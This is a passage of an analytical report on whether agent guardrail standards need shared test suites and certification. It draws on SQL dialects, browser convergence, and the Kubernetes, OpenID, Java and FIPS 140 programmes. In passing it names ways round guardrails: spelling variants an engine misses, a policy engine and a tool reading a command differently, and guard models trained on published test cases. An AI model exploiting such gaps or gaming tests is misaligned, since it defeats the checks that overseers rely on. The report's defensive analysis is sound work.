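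Buyers of agent guardrails may well behave like buyers of databases. They will accept a proprietary feature that solves an immediate problem, and a vendor with a large market share will have little reason to make switching easy. A certificate for a minimal level of conformance would not prevent this, especially if that level omits the features that differ between vendors.

But dialects are a bigger problem for guardrails than for databases. An organisation may load one policy into a gateway and a coding agent's hook on the same day, so it meets the differences immediately and not only when it changes vendors. Someone also tends to complain about wrong query results, such as a customer whose order is missing. When an engine wrongly allows an action, the agent carries on and nobody has a reason to complain. An attacker can also search for a spelling of "admin" that one engine misses.

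Guardrail makers have an advantage in timing over SQL's committee, which had to write its standard around products that customers already depended on. Policy files are short and mostly new, so changing the meaning of a missing field would break few of them today.

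## The record of web browsers: shared tests and convergence

SQL databases kept their dialects during years of official testing and after it ended. Web browsers began as separate programs that handled many pages differently, but they have grown much more alike. No law required browser makers to run any of the tests described here.

### Pages with mistakes in them

HTML, the language of web pages, marks up text with tags. For example, `<p>` opens a paragraph and `</p>` closes it, while `<em>` and `</em>` do the same for emphasis. A browser turns the tags into a tree of elements, which determines what the page looks like and what its scripts can find.

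The early standards dealt only with correct pages. HTML 4, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), expressly did not define how browsers should handle errors, as Ishikawa (2003) noted on a W3C mailing list. But most real pages had errors, so each browser maker had to devise its own way of handling them. According to Zbarsky (2007), the makers reverse-engineered one another's browsers until common errors gave the same visible result, though edge cases still differed.

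Ian Hickson, the editor of what became HTML5, tried one of these edge cases in four browsers. It closes two tags in the wrong order:

```
<em><p>X</em>Y</p>
```

Pieters's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book on how browsers read HTML, reprints Hickson's findings. In Internet Explorer the letter Y had two parents, so the result wasn't a tree, and a script that walked through such a page could loop forever. Opera built a proper tree with the Y inside the emphasised part, but displayed the Y without emphasis. Safari built one tree and then moved the paragraph when it reached the error, by which time a script might already have used the old position. Mozilla's result could depend on where the network split the page into packets.

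Hickson wanted a rule that always produced a tree, that needed no separate explanation of how the page looked, and that gave the same answer whatever the network did. Only Safari's method qualified. The current version of the rule is in WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*. (WHATWG is the group that Opera, Mozilla and Apple set up after the W3C decided in 2004 to stop work on HTML.) When the browser reaches `</em>`, it moves the paragraph out of the emphasis, creates a new `em` inside the paragraph and puts the X there. The Y then goes into the paragraph without emphasis. The required tree is:

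```
body
  em   (empty)
  p
    em
      "X"
    "Y"
```

The standard lets browsers stop reading at an error, but if they continue, they must recover exactly as it describes. In practice no browser stops, according to Pieters's *Chapter 2. The HTML parser*. Section 5.3 of Microsoft's Policy Engine draft gives an engine much more freedom when it receives a number as text.

Hickson announced the first draft of these rules in February 2006. Firefox shipped a parser that followed them in March 2011, Safari in July 2011, and Opera and Internet Explorer in late summer 2012. Even with a detailed text to work from, these browsers took five to six and a half years to converge.

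In a 2007 exchange quoted by Stachowiak (2007), Gareth Hay objected that browser makers would go on handling errors however they liked. Henri Sivonen replied that defined error recovery was a stable equilibrium and that strictly rejecting bad pages was an unstable one. Strict rejection is probably unstable because the first browser to display bad pages would win users from the others. Sivonen was right about recovery, and the history of XHTML, a stricter version of HTML, is consistent with his claim about strict rejection. XHTML's rules required software to halt normal processing at a syntax error, but most sites labelled their XHTML pages as ordinary HTML, so browsers used their error-tolerant parser.

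The rules also had to suit existing pages. When someone proposed a tidier tree for a similar fragment, Hickson rejected it in *Tag Soup* because it would put a line break in the middle of text on real sites. Browser makers would not adopt a rule that made their browsers less compatible with existing pages, even faulty ones.

Differences in error handling could also be dangerous. Internet Explorer 6 accepted the backtick character as a quotation mark, while other browsers did not. A site could check a visitor's text with a correct parser, find no script in it and publish it. Internet Explorer could then read the same text as containing a script and run it. In 2009, the HTML standard made backticks an error where they posed this risk. The same kind of attack works on an agent guardrail if the policy engine and the tool read a command differently.

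### What the Acid tests achieved

Web developers were pressing for consistency before HTML5, partly through test pages that anyone could open in a browser. The first Acid test, from 1998, checked page layout. The Web Standards Project, a campaign group, released Acid2 in 2005. It draws a smiling face if the browser passes. Hickson's Acid3, from 2008, runs 100 small tests and scores the browser out of 100.

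Within about a month of Acid2's release, Safari and Opera had changed how they handled tables. Internet Explorer 8 followed in 2009. Acid3 set off a race. In WebKit's *Scenes from an Acid Test*, a developer of Safari's engine recalls hearing that Opera was about to announce a score of 98. The team realised it had fixes under way for most of its remaining failures and could probably pass by the end of the day. The Web Standards Project (2008) celebrated with the headline "Acid3 Passed in 23 Days!"

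Critics thought the race to pass Acid3 rewarded the wrong work. Baron (2008), a Firefox developer, did not believe anyone could build a fair measure of standards support, because somebody has to decide which standards count and how much. Acid3 also included only tests that Firefox or Safari failed at the time. Mike Shaver of Mozilla, quoted in *Acid Redux* (Meyer, 2008), wanted tests chosen by how good the web would be if every browser passed them, rather than by how much each browser would have to improve.

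Firefox scored 97 out of 100 on the Acid3 test for a long time. Limi explained in *Mythbusting* that Firefox would probably never implement what the last three points required. One objection was to a little-used way of embedding fonts. According to Wikipedia's article on Acid3, Limi also believed that some browsers had added features only to raise their scores. The test's developers later changed it, and Firefox 4 then scored 100. By 2017 the standards had changed so much that current versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox no longer passed the test as written.

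Acid2 had a more lasting side effect. Under the official rules, a table ended the paragraph before it, but Internet Explorer put the table inside the paragraph, and some older pages relied on that. Acid2 required the official behavior. To pass, browser makers adopted it for modern pages and kept Internet Explorer's behavior for pages in an older style. In 2009 Pieters studied 50 affected sites and concluded that WHATWG had to either write both behaviors into the standard or change Acid2. Hickson wrote both into the standard and added a comment in which he blamed Acid2 and regretted not having realised that he could change the specification instead. Acid2 had carried more weight than the standard, as the C committee had feared concrete tests would.

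### How a test becomes part of a standard

Browser makers now share a much larger suite called web-platform-tests. According to WHATWG's *Testsuite*, it holds the tests for WHATWG and W3C standards in one public repository, and its contributors include browser engineers and the standards' editors. The implementer most eager to add a feature may write the tests while building it, according to WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017). Contributors also write tests just to find out what browsers currently do, before anyone discusses a new rule.

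Much of the sharing is automatic. In 2021, Freed's *Modify WPTs to check for standards mode documents* updated some tests in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, to match a pending change to the HTML standard. A bot then copied the update to the shared suite. Competitors can therefore run the tests that Google's engineers write for their own browser. web.dev's *Interop 2026* (2026) explains that automated systems run selected tests continuously in each major browser and that a public dashboard displays the pass rates.

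The tests matter more because WHATWG ties them to the text. Under its *Working Mode*, the procedure for changing standards, a change to the requirements must have support from implementers and should come with new or revised tests. Someone must also file a bug against every browser that fails those tests. A new feature needs the support of at least two implementers. Van Kesteren writes in *Working mode* that requiring tests and implementer support was the biggest change in the group's methods since 2004.

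WHATWG is also strict about the choices that C and SQL leave to implementers. Anyone who proposes optional or implementation-defined behavior needs a very good reason, and disagreement between browser makers doesn't count: "Implementation disagreement should not result in implementation-defined behavior or optional features." When browser makers disagree, editors look for a solution everyone accepts, study what existing pages expect, or go with the majority. This policy would have ruled out many of the compromises in the SQL standard.

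The W3C has a similar *Testing policy*, under which each change in requirements should generally come with a change to the shared test suite or a reason for leaving the suite alone. Before a specification can become a full W3C standard, its working group must also show implementation experience, usually with two or more independent implementations. This is meant to check the text as well as the software, because if two teams build from the same document and their products behave differently, either one of them has made a mistake or the document is unclear.

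WHATWG requires two implementers to back a feature before it enters a standard, but they don't need to have finished building it (Denicola, 2019). Denicola, a WHATWG editor, explained that this lets people build from one complete specification without piecing together unfinished proposals. However, it also means a rule can enter the text before two working products have tested it.

### Interop scores from 2021 to 2026

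Web-platform-tests covers far more than browser makers can fix in a year, so they agree on priorities through the Interop project. The project began as Compat 2021, without anyone from the Safari or Firefox teams. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a consultancy that works on browser engines, now take part.

The group's selection process is public. According to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026), the group looks for features with a stable standard and good tests, then weighs developer surveys and bug reports against the engineering time available. For 2026, it received more than 150 proposals and combined 33 of them into 20 focus areas.

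Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2025* (2025) defines the Interop score as the percentage of selected tests that pass in all the major browser engines. The figures below come from Mozilla and from WebKit's *The success of Interop 2024!* and *Interop 2025*. The 2026 project is still running.

| Year | Browser versions | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | released | – | 83% to 87% |
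| 2024 | released | 46% | 95% |
| 2025 | released | 25% | 95% |
| 2025 | experimental | 29% | 97% |

The score dropped from 95% at the end of 2024 to 25% at the start of 2025 because the group replaced most of the areas with new ones. It chose these partly because browsers handled them differently. The scores therefore show progress within a year but can't be used to show a trend across years.

A combined score is also harder to raise than an individual one. At the end of 2025, the released versions of Chrome and Firefox each scored 99, and Edge and Safari each scored 98. Their failures add up to six percentage points, so about 94% of the tests would have passed in all four browsers if no two had failed the same test. If the failures had overlapped as much as possible, 98% would have passed in all four. The combined score was 95%, which suggests that the browsers mostly failed different tests,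 apart from Chrome and Edge, which share an engine. The combined score is the useful one for an author who wants a page to work in every browser, and it would be for an author whose policy has to work on several engines.

Browsers have come to agree more on how to read web addresses, which a guardrail with an allow-list of hosts must also do. When web addresses became a focus area in 2023, fewer than 80% of the tests for them passed in all browsers, a strikingly low share for something so basic. By the end of 2024, the figure was 94.5%.

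### What a high score can hide

Mozilla found that a browser could score well on two of the 2025 focus areas and still behave differently from other browsers. One of these areas was anchor positioning, which attaches a menu or tooltip to another part of the page. Some necessary tests were missing, and some existing tests contradicted the specification, usually because someone had written them to match a particular browser. Jake Archibald of Mozilla recalls trying anchor positioning when only Chrome and Safari had it and getting "wildly inconsistent" results even in simple cases.

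Mozilla delayed the features in Firefox instead of copying the behavior the faulty tests required just to raise its score. It reported the problems and pressed the standards groups to deal with them. The specifications became clearer and the tests improved. This worked because a competitor was building the features from the specifications and had a reason to complain.

The score also leaves out whatever the group did not select, including things that nobody can yet test well. Igalia's *Interop 2026 Focus Areas Announced* explains that proposals lacking tests, or the equipment to run them, usually become "investigations" rather than focus areas. Developers had asked for the image format JPEG XL for years, but Kardell and Meyer report that its tests are too few and too narrow in range for it to be a focus area. Another investigation covers how phone browsers resize a page when a keyboard appears.

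The weights given to the selected areas are also a judgment. According to WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026*, four new features make up 20% of the 2026 score. Since there are 20 areas in all, each seems to count equally, however many people use it. The group also works by consensus, and Microsoft's Edge team, which publishes its own dashboard of developer requests, says that developers want more than this process selects.

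Baron's objection to Acid3 therefore also applies to Interop, but less strongly. The group revises its selection every year and can correct a bad test, so a browser maker gains less from building a feature just to pass the tests.

### Web SQL Database and the single engine

Web SQL Database let web pages store data on a user's computer and search it with SQL. Safari, Chrome and Opera supported it, and many developers liked it, but all three browsers used the same database engine, SQLite. It therefore did not meet the W3C's requirement for independent implementations and never became a standard.

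The W3C's working group abandoned the Web SQL specification in November 2010. Hickson (2010) writes in *Web SQL Database* that the specification had reached an impasse because it needed several independent implementations to proceed, and every interested implementer had used SQLite. The last version required browsers to support the dialect of SQLite 3.6.19, according to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*.

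Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010) explained why Web SQL was not a standard. SQL has many dialects, nobody had defined a suitable subset for the web, and the best description of SQLite's dialect was SQLite's own manual. Mozilla also didn't want later changes in SQLite to affect web pages. Updates did cause trouble, but because Chrome needed them while the specification required the behavior of one old version. SQLite's developers had not designed it to run hostile commands from strangers, so Google had to keep installing security fixes.

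Many developers were angry at the decision. Commenters on Mozilla's article said that SQLite worked, that its makers had documented it, and that somebody could simply write down its SQL dialect. Maynard (2011) complained that the W3C had killed Web SQL because SQLite was too good, which sounded like "a catastrophic failure of the W3C process". The complaints had some merit, since users lost a powerful query language and its replacement, IndexedDB, took more code for the same job. Firefox never supported Web SQL, Safari dropped it in 2019, and Chrome kept it until version 119.

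In 2013 a developer offered to hire experts to write the missing definition of SQL. Jonas Sicking said that reviving the specification would require at least a specified dialect and two independent, production-quality databases that implemented exactly that dialect at similar speeds. Barstow (2013) saw no consensus to reopen the matter and closed the discussion.

IndexedDB shows that sharing code was not in itself the problem. Mozilla said its version might use SQLite internally. But the specification defined what a page could request without reference to SQLite, so Mozilla could update or replace the database without changing what pages relied on. According to *Web SQL Database* (Lawson, 2014), every major browser had shipped a version of IndexedDB by 2014.

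The Agent Control Specification is somewhere between Web SQL and IndexedDB because it has its own written text, but its language kits share a native core.

### Why browsers converged

Shared engines explain some of the convergence. Edge now uses Chrome's engine, which began as a copy of Safari's, so counting four browsers overstates the number of independent readings of a standard. But Firefox, Safari, Opera and Internet Explorer all adopted the HTML5 parser when each had its own engine. In 2025 Firefox's score rose from 46 to 99 and Safari's from 43 to 99, though neither uses Chrome's engine.

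Money and the small number of browser makers probably made convergence possible, but they didn't cause it on their own. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* explains that the organisations that develop browser engines appoint the members of its Steering Group. The people who settle disputes can therefore also have the result built. The work is also expensive. Mozilla, which calls Firefox's the only engine not owned by billionaires, says that the 2026 areas commit it to more work than its competitors. But there were only a few major browser makers in 2006 as well, Microsoft among them, and they handled one misplaced tag in four different ways.

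Pressure from developers and users better explains why browser makers wanted to converge. If a page fails in one browser, the reader can open it in another within a minute, whereas a company may need years to change its database. But this pressure existed before HTML5 too, and it led browser makers to copy one another's visible behavior and neglect edge cases. HTML5 and the shared tests supplied what they had lacked, which was an agreed answer for each case and a way to see who had departed from it.

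The tests' contribution is hard to measure because browser makers help choose the Interop areas and may choose work they already planned. WebKit's team says it argued for areas that would need a lot of engineering in Safari. This suggests that the project influences priorities, but the team has an obvious interest in saying so. Comparing the selected features with similar ones that narrowly missed selection would help, but nobody appears to have done this.

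Guardrail vendors would face more one-sided pressure, because customers complain mostly about wrong denials. If vendors converged only in response to complaints, as browser makers did before HTML5, their engines could easily all end up allowing doubtful actions.

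## The record of certification in other software standards

A browser maker that fails the shared web-platform-tests may lose some users but no legal rights. Under a certification programme, a vendor that fails can also lose the right to use a trademark or lose the government as a customer. These added consequences could matter for guardrails, because customers rarely complain when an engine wrongly allows an action. Programmes for Kubernetes, OpenID Connect, Java and cryptographic software have each tried a different version of this approach, and each has had difficulties.

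### Certified Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines, and many companies sell their own versions of it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) lets a company use the trademark "Certified Kubernetes" if its version passes a public test suite. The suite checks the version's APIs, the commands other programs use to control it. CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* reports over 90 certified offerings.

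A company seeking certification runs the tests itself and sends the results to CNCF, which publishes them once the company starts using the trademark. CNCF members and non-profit organisations pay nothing. According to CNCF, any other company pays the same amount as it would for membership.

Vendors who test their own products could cheat. CNCF's main defence is that customers can repeat the tests, and vendors must let them do so. If a customer's results show a failure, the Linux Foundation, CNCF's parent organisation, can give the vendor 30 days to pass again. A vendor that doesn't pass must remove the trademark from its website and marketing.

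Customers can repeat only the tests that exist, and for years some of Kubernetes' own APIs had none, so two certified products could differ on any of those APIs. CNCF (2022) describes weekly checks to stop developers from declaring new APIs stable without a conformance test. An interview published by Kubernetes (2023) still mentioned work on "untested APIs".

Each certificate applies to one version of Kubernetes and lasts until 12 months after that version's release or nine months after the next version's release, whichever is later. *Your v1.27 Certified Kubernetes Expires May 15, 2024* (Váncsa) shows how this rule applied to StarlingX, a product of the Open Infrastructure Foundation. Kubernetes 1.27 came out on 11 April 2023 and 1.28 on 15 August, so the certificate for 1.27 would run out on 15 May 2024 unless StarlingX certified a newer version. Váncsa forwarded CNCF's warning to the developers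 on the evening of 24 April. The next morning an engineer apologised for forgetting to pass on the test results and attached results for 1.28 from a March build. Renewal is easy when developers already run the suite as part of their work.

Vendors can also change a certified product without retesting it. The Linux Foundation requires new results only if it learns that the changed product no longer conforms. Vendors can therefore release security fixes without waiting for a new certificate, but there may be no outside check that the fixed product still passes.

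CNCF is reluctant to vouch for the result. Its programme page invites vendors to submit results for "review and certification by the CNCF", but its terms forbid them to describe a product as "certified by CNCF". The terms also disclaim every warranty. A buyer still gets more than most software provides: the vendor's public test results, a reviewer's acceptance of them and the right to repeat the tests.

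### The Kubernetes AI programme

CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025) announced a second programme, for platforms that run AI, which began on 11 November 2025. A platform must first pass the ordinary Kubernetes tests. The additional requirements cover areas such as specialised AI chips, networking and security. The platform must also support agents and be able to confine them to a sandbox, but none of the requirements covers whether a guardrail applies its policy correctly.

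The new programme started with much weaker checks than the old one. According to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*, a vendor fills in a checklist and links to public evidence, which may be only documentation. CNCF then reviews the submission, usually within ten business days. The certificate lasts a year and covers one product in one configuration, so versions for the cloud and for isolated networks need separate certificates.

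The number of certified platforms grew from 18 to 31 by March 2026. In the announcement, CNCF's chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, describes updates that include "rigorous, automated verification", but the announcement lists automated testing as a plan for later in the year (CNCF, 2026). In September, Cozystack could still get a certificate for Kubernetes 1.35 with a self-assessment against twelve requirements (Cozystack, 2026).

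Under the process in Kubernetes' *wg-ai-conformance*, every requirement added from version 1.37 onwards must have an automated test. Each requirement starts as a recommendation and becomes compulsory later, which gives vendors time to adapt. Muñoz and Goyal (2026) report in *From Working Group to SIG Architecture* that the programme has become a permanent part of the Kubernetes project's architecture group.

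At the launch, industry analysts asked why Nvidia had such a small part in the programme. In TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts*, Aniszczyk answers that Nvidia took part in meetings but didn't sell the kind of service the programme certifies. That is a fair answer, but much of the AI software on a certified platform also depends on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for programming its chips, and certification doesn't make that software any easier to move to another company's chips.

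### OpenID Connect

OpenID Connect is a protocol that lets people sign in to one service with an account from another. Its publisher, the OpenID Foundation, also publishes the Authorization API standard for policy decision points. As the foundation explained when it launched its certification programme, an organisation gets certified by running the foundation's test suite on its own service and then signing a public declaration that the service conforms to one or more profiles. A profile is a set of requirements for a particular use.

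The OpenID Foundation's *What is Self-Certification* warns that whoever signs a certification may be liable under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. An archived version of the foundation's FAQ adds that the signer may also owe damages to anyone who relied on a false declaration. A signed statement about specific tests leaves much less room for argument than advertising a product as "standards-compliant", which also carries some legal risk.

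An OpenID certificate applies to one deployment, meaning the service as it runs at a particular address. A company that runs the same service at a second address needs another certificate. For an operator of guardrails, a certificate for a deployment would be more useful than one for a product, because settings such as whether a guardrail fails open or closed can differ between customers.

According to the OpenID Foundation's *Self-Certification Fee Schedule*, certifying each new deployment costs members $700 and non-members $3,500, and open-source projects may get a waiver. These fees don't cover the programme's costs. Under its *Third-Party Support Certification Policy*, the foundation reports that it has subsidised the programme heavily from the start and employs experts to maintain the test suites. Low fees probably attract more participants, but they leave the programme dependent on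 a sponsor, as the NIST SQL Test Suite was until NIST's budget tightened.

OpenID certificates do not expire, according to *OpenID self-certification*, an article by the vendor Cloudentity. This is a bigger weakness. Cloudentity automates the tests to keep its own certification up to date, but a less careful company could rewrite its sign-in software and go on displaying a certificate from years before. The foundation has nevertheless kept expanding the programme. Biometric Update's *OpenID Foundation launching self-certification program for 3 specs in Feb 2026* describes its extension to three specifications for digital credentials.

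### Java and Apache Harmony

Sun Microsystems, which created Java, let other organisations build their own versions from its specification. Under the specification's licence, they had to prove compatibility by passing Sun's Java Compatibility Kit, one of a family of test suites called Technology Compatibility Kits. Sun licensed the kit separately, so it could set the terms on which competitors could prove their products compatible.

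The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that publishes open-source software, ran into this with Apache Harmony, an effort to write a new version of Java independently of Sun's code. By April 2007, Harmony implemented more than 95% of the Java 5 API and could run common programs such as Eclipse, according to InfoQ (2007). Its developers then needed the kit to demonstrate compatibility.

In its *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, the Apache Software Foundation objected to a "field of use" clause that limited what people could do with software that had passed the tests. eWeek explained that the terms could, for example, forbid products based on Harmony from running on mobile devices. Apache would have had to rewrite its own open-source licence to enforce such a ban. The analyst firm RedMonk (2007) at first thought the clause fairly innocuous but came to agree with Apache's reading.

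In its contract dispute with Sun, Apache argued that the clause broke an agreement Sun had signed as a member of the body that develops Java, and that it protected part of Sun's commercial business. Apache acknowledged in its *FAQ* that many others had licensed the kit, and said it had no objection to Sun charging commercial companies for it. When Apache later voted against a new Java specification in protest, many companies, including Google and HP, voted in favour, according to Linux Magazine's *Apache's Ongoing Licensing Bout with Sun*. Oracle took over the dispute along with Java and also refused to license the kit for Harmony without the clause.

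Harmony was the kind of independent implementation that can reveal ambiguities in a specification. The owner of the test suite kept it from proving its compatibility for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests or the behavior of the software. A publisher of a policy specification that also sells an enforcement engine could develop the same conflict of interest if it controlled a compulsory test suite.

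### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and manages keys. Federal agencies that protect data with cryptography need validated modules. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, new purchases have required a certificate under the latest edition, FIPS 140-3, since 21 September 2026. Existing systems can keep modules that passed under the previous edition within the last five years.

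A vendor can't validate its own module, so it hires an accredited laboratory. The laboratory reviews the design documents and source code, tests the algorithms and functions, and examines the source of random numbers, according to Lawlor's conference slides (2025). It then sends its report to NIST and a Canadian government partner for review, which can't begin until the laboratory pays NIST a fee.

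All this is slow and expensive. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the total cost at $200,000 or more, enough for 57 OpenID Connect certificates at the non-member price, and the time at 18 to 30 months. Much of that time goes on waiting for a reviewer:

- In October 2025, Lawlor put the wait at about 13 to 15 months. The programme was aiming for six months by the end of the year and no queue by mid-2026.
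- ABI Research, in an undated analysis from before the September 2026 deadline, put it at close to two years.
- Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reported in May 2026 that the backlog had shrunk significantly over the past year. Archer's company, SafeLogic, sells cryptographic modules and had just submitted one.

The queue is probably shorter than it was in 2025 but may not have disappeared. NIST's *Modules In Process List*, updated on 24 November 2026, still says that NIST assigns reports to reviewers "as resources become available".

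NIST had already tried to clear the queue in 2024 by offering interim validations for modules that had been waiting since before January of that year, as Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* describes. Lawlor found that these did little to shorten the wait. The government shutdown of October 2025 exposed another weakness, because reviewers counted as essential and kept working while the staff who handled fees did not. NIST is also developing automation for parts of the process, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*.

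Long waits are especially awkward when software needs repairs, because a certificate applies to the version that the laboratory tested. If the vendor fixes a flaw, the certificate does not cover the fixed version until the programme accepts the change. In the meantime, a customer may have to choose between certified code with a known flaw and repaired code without a certificate.

A certified version falls behind even when it has no flaw. Geomys, which maintains the cryptographic module for the programming language Go, submits frozen versions for validation and lets programmers select one by number. While one version was in review, Geomys released version 1.26.0, with faster code for a newer encryption method. It had finished testing the new version but couldn't submit the report because it was waiting for another certificate for the source of random numbers. A guardrail vendor that released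 an update every month and faced the wait Lawlor describes would have issued at least a dozen newer versions before the review began.

### The four designs compared

| | Certified Kubernetes | OpenID Connect | Java Compatibility Kit | FIPS 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CNCF | OpenID Foundation | Sun, then Oracle | NIST and a Canadian partner |
| Who pays | free for members and non-profits; other companies pay the price of membership | applicants, with a subsidy from the foundation | commercial licensees | the vendor |
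| What the tests cover | required APIs | a running sign-in service | an implementation of Java | design, source code, algorithms, random numbers |
| Who does the testing | the vendor, and any customer who wants to | the organisation that runs the service | the licensee | an accredited laboratory |
| What failure costs | the trademark | the certificate, with possible liability for a false declaration | the proof of compatibility that the specification licence requires | new federal sales |
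| How it handles versions | certificates expire as new versions appear | one deployment, no expiry | a kit for each Java specification | one tested version of a module |
| What went wrong | some APIs had no tests | old certificates stay valid, and fees don't cover costs | the licence terms kept out an open-source competitor | long queues, and updates that outrun the certificate |

Open tests suit deterministic engines well, because customers can check a vendor's results and new vendors can show that their engines conform without an established company's permission. A vendor that writes its code to pass the tests also ends up following the specification, as long as the tests are correct and cover enough of it. Open tests are riskier for guard models, because a developer can train a model on the published cases without making it better at applying policies in general. A certification programme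 for guard models would probably need to keep some cases secret until the test and put someone other than a competing vendor in charge of them.

Whether to require a laboratory depends on what an outsider can observe. Anyone with access to a Kubernetes product can call its APIs and compare the replies. Whether random numbers are unpredictable is far harder to tell from outside, so FIPS 140 has good reason to require source code review. A tester can observe most of a guardrail's behavior from outside by sending a tool call and seeing whether the tool runs. But Shaw's suite for Oathpost could detect some dropped arguments only by recording requests inside the system. A self-test for guardrails would need the same access, as would customers who wanted to repeat it.

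A trademark is easy to withdraw, but it influences only vendors whose customers look for it. A legal duty applies to every vendor that wants the government's business, but it makes the government depend on the speed of its own reviewers. The OpenID Foundation's signed declaration is a useful compromise because testing stays cheap and vendors face legal penalties for false statements, without a government office having to approve each product first.

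FIPS 140 ties a certificate so closely to the tested code that updates have to wait, whereas an OpenID Connect certificate can remain in place after the software it was issued for has been replaced. CNCF's rolling expiry seems the best of the four approaches for products that change often. However, it tolerates untested changes between versions, which would be risky for a guardrail because a small change in how the engine handles a missing field can turn a denial into a permission. The Kubernetes tests are automated, so CNCF could ask vendors to rerun them on every release without creating a queue.

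### Whether certification changes how products behave

Case histories show how a certification programme can fail. A single dispute is enough to show that a test licence can shut out a competitor, and a single backlog that compulsory review can delay updates. But case histories are much weaker evidence of whether certification made products behave more alike, because nobody knows how the same products would have behaved without it.

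With Kubernetes, for example, it is hard to tell how much certification itself made products consistent. According to TechTarget, Aniszczyk said in a keynote at CNCF's own conference that conformance "basically brought the whole industry together", and the programme grew from 10 participants to more than 100. But certified products are largely versions of the same open-source code, so they would agree on a great deal even if CNCF had never tested them. Companies that already conformed also had the most reason to apply.

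CNCF's public results can't show how much certification changed products, because vendors submit results only after passing. A product that failed at first and then improved looks the same in the record as one that was always right, and a product whose maker gave up doesn't appear at all. The study Gorman cites on NIST's SQL testing doesn't help much either, because it estimated how much money the programme saved, not how much it changed the databases.

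The Kubernetes AI programme could provide better evidence, because its requirements start as recommendations and become compulsory at different times. Once automated tests exist, researchers could run them on certified and uncertified platforms before and after each requirement becomes compulsory. Suppose the pass rate on one requirement rose from 60% to 90% when it became compulsory, while the rate on similar requirements that were still optional rose from 60% to 70%. About 20 percentage points of the increase would then plausibly come from making it compulsory. The researchers would have to run the tests themselves, publish the failures, and check that CNCF hadn't made the requirement compulsory because most vendors were about to meet it anyway.

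## Should agent safety standards require test suites and certification?

Several organisations already test or certify agent software, but most check message formats, record-keeping or a company's general controls. AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation group that wrote the Authorization API, has an unfinished plan that comes closest to testing whether different vendors' engines give the same verdict.

### Microsoft's three levels

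Microsoft's programme for its Agent Governance Toolkit is the one aimed most directly at guardrails. Its lowest level, Baseline, has six requirements on policy decisions and audit records, such as intercepting every tool call before it runs and denying the call if evaluation fails. Standard adds six more, including a cryptographic identity for each agent. Advanced is for cases where a regulator or customer can't trust the operator, and adds five more, including keeping the signing key in special hardware.

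Nine files of Python tests, one for each of the toolkit's specifications, cover these requirements. To claim a level, a company runs the tests for that level, links to the results and submits a pull request (a proposed change to a shared file) that adds its product to Microsoft's list of adopters. The company must have at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. A company with a closed product may show its results to the maintainers under a confidentiality agreement. A claim stays valid indefinitely for the specification version it covered.

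These tests probably can't be run as they stand on an engine written by somebody else. Microsoft's instructions install its own Python packages and run the tests on them, with no setting for connecting a different engine. A company with an engine in Java would apparently have to rewrite the tests or wrap its engine in Python. The outside products on the list don't settle the question, because neither seems to be an independent implementation of the policy specification. Provedit's product takes decisions the toolkit has already made and signs them again for an audit trail, and Nobulex's supplies receipts for audit trails.

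The evidence is also hard for a buyer to check. Microsoft lists its own .NET library at the Standard level but mentions tests in only two areas, policy and identity. Standard requires six test files, and even Baseline requires the audit tests, which the .NET entry doesn't mention. The library may well pass them, but a buyer can't tell from the list. Companies file their claims in Microsoft's *Adopters* register, which in June 2026 had columns for industry, use case, starting date and contact, but none for the level claimed or the test results.

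A summary score can also hide partial compliance. Microsoft credits the toolkit with meeting all 25 requirements in the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework. The underlying *ATF Conformance Assessment* (Microsoft, 2026) marks five of the first fifteen as only partly met but counts them as met. It includes a clear disclaimer that it is an internal self-assessment, not a certification or outside audit.

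### Tests for the protocols that agents use

The Model Context Protocol has a more developed system, described in *SDK Tiers*, that sorts its official software libraries into three tiers. A Tier 1 library must pass all the applicable required tests, and a Tier 2 library must pass 80% of them. Tier 3 has no minimum. A working group assigns the tiers and can demote a Tier 1 library if any test fails continuously for four weeks.

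The project also changed how it writes the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* requires a test for any change to the protocol's visible behavior before the change can become final. A file must link every "must" and "should" in the new text to a check or explain its omission. If a test and the text disagree, the text takes precedence, and a disputed test doesn't count towards a library's grade until the maintainers resolve the dispute. Anyone may run the suite. According to Carleton (2026), who leads the testing work at Anthropic, the July 2026 version was the first to go through this process.

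The same rule would have helped Microsoft's Policy Engine draft. Anyone writing tests for both "the first matching rule wins" and "a deny from any source blocks the action" would soon have found a case where no engine could pass both.

Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, has an official test kit that runs against a live server. The *a2a elixir* project uses it to check its separate implementation. A second kit, the A2A Project's *a2a-itk*, runs different libraries together. It runs short checks for each proposed change and longer, multi-step checks every night.

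Public tests don't guarantee compliance. In *a2a-compliance*, UltraSkye relays a report from the protocol's maintainers that compliance among real Agent2Agent services is close to zero, although many sites advertise support. The report is second-hand, and UltraSkye offers its own checking tool, but the claim is easy to believe for a young protocol whose users rarely see the messages. An independent project has begun to collect such data for the Model Context Protocol. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* covers 39 public servers and 23 authorization requirements, with observations for 611 of the 897 combinations by early November 2026.

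None of these protocol tests covers the decision to allow or block a tool call. A gateway can pass every Model Context Protocol test and still let the customer email out, because the protocol defines how a program requests a tool but not whether the organisation permits it.

### AuthZEN's attempt to test verdicts

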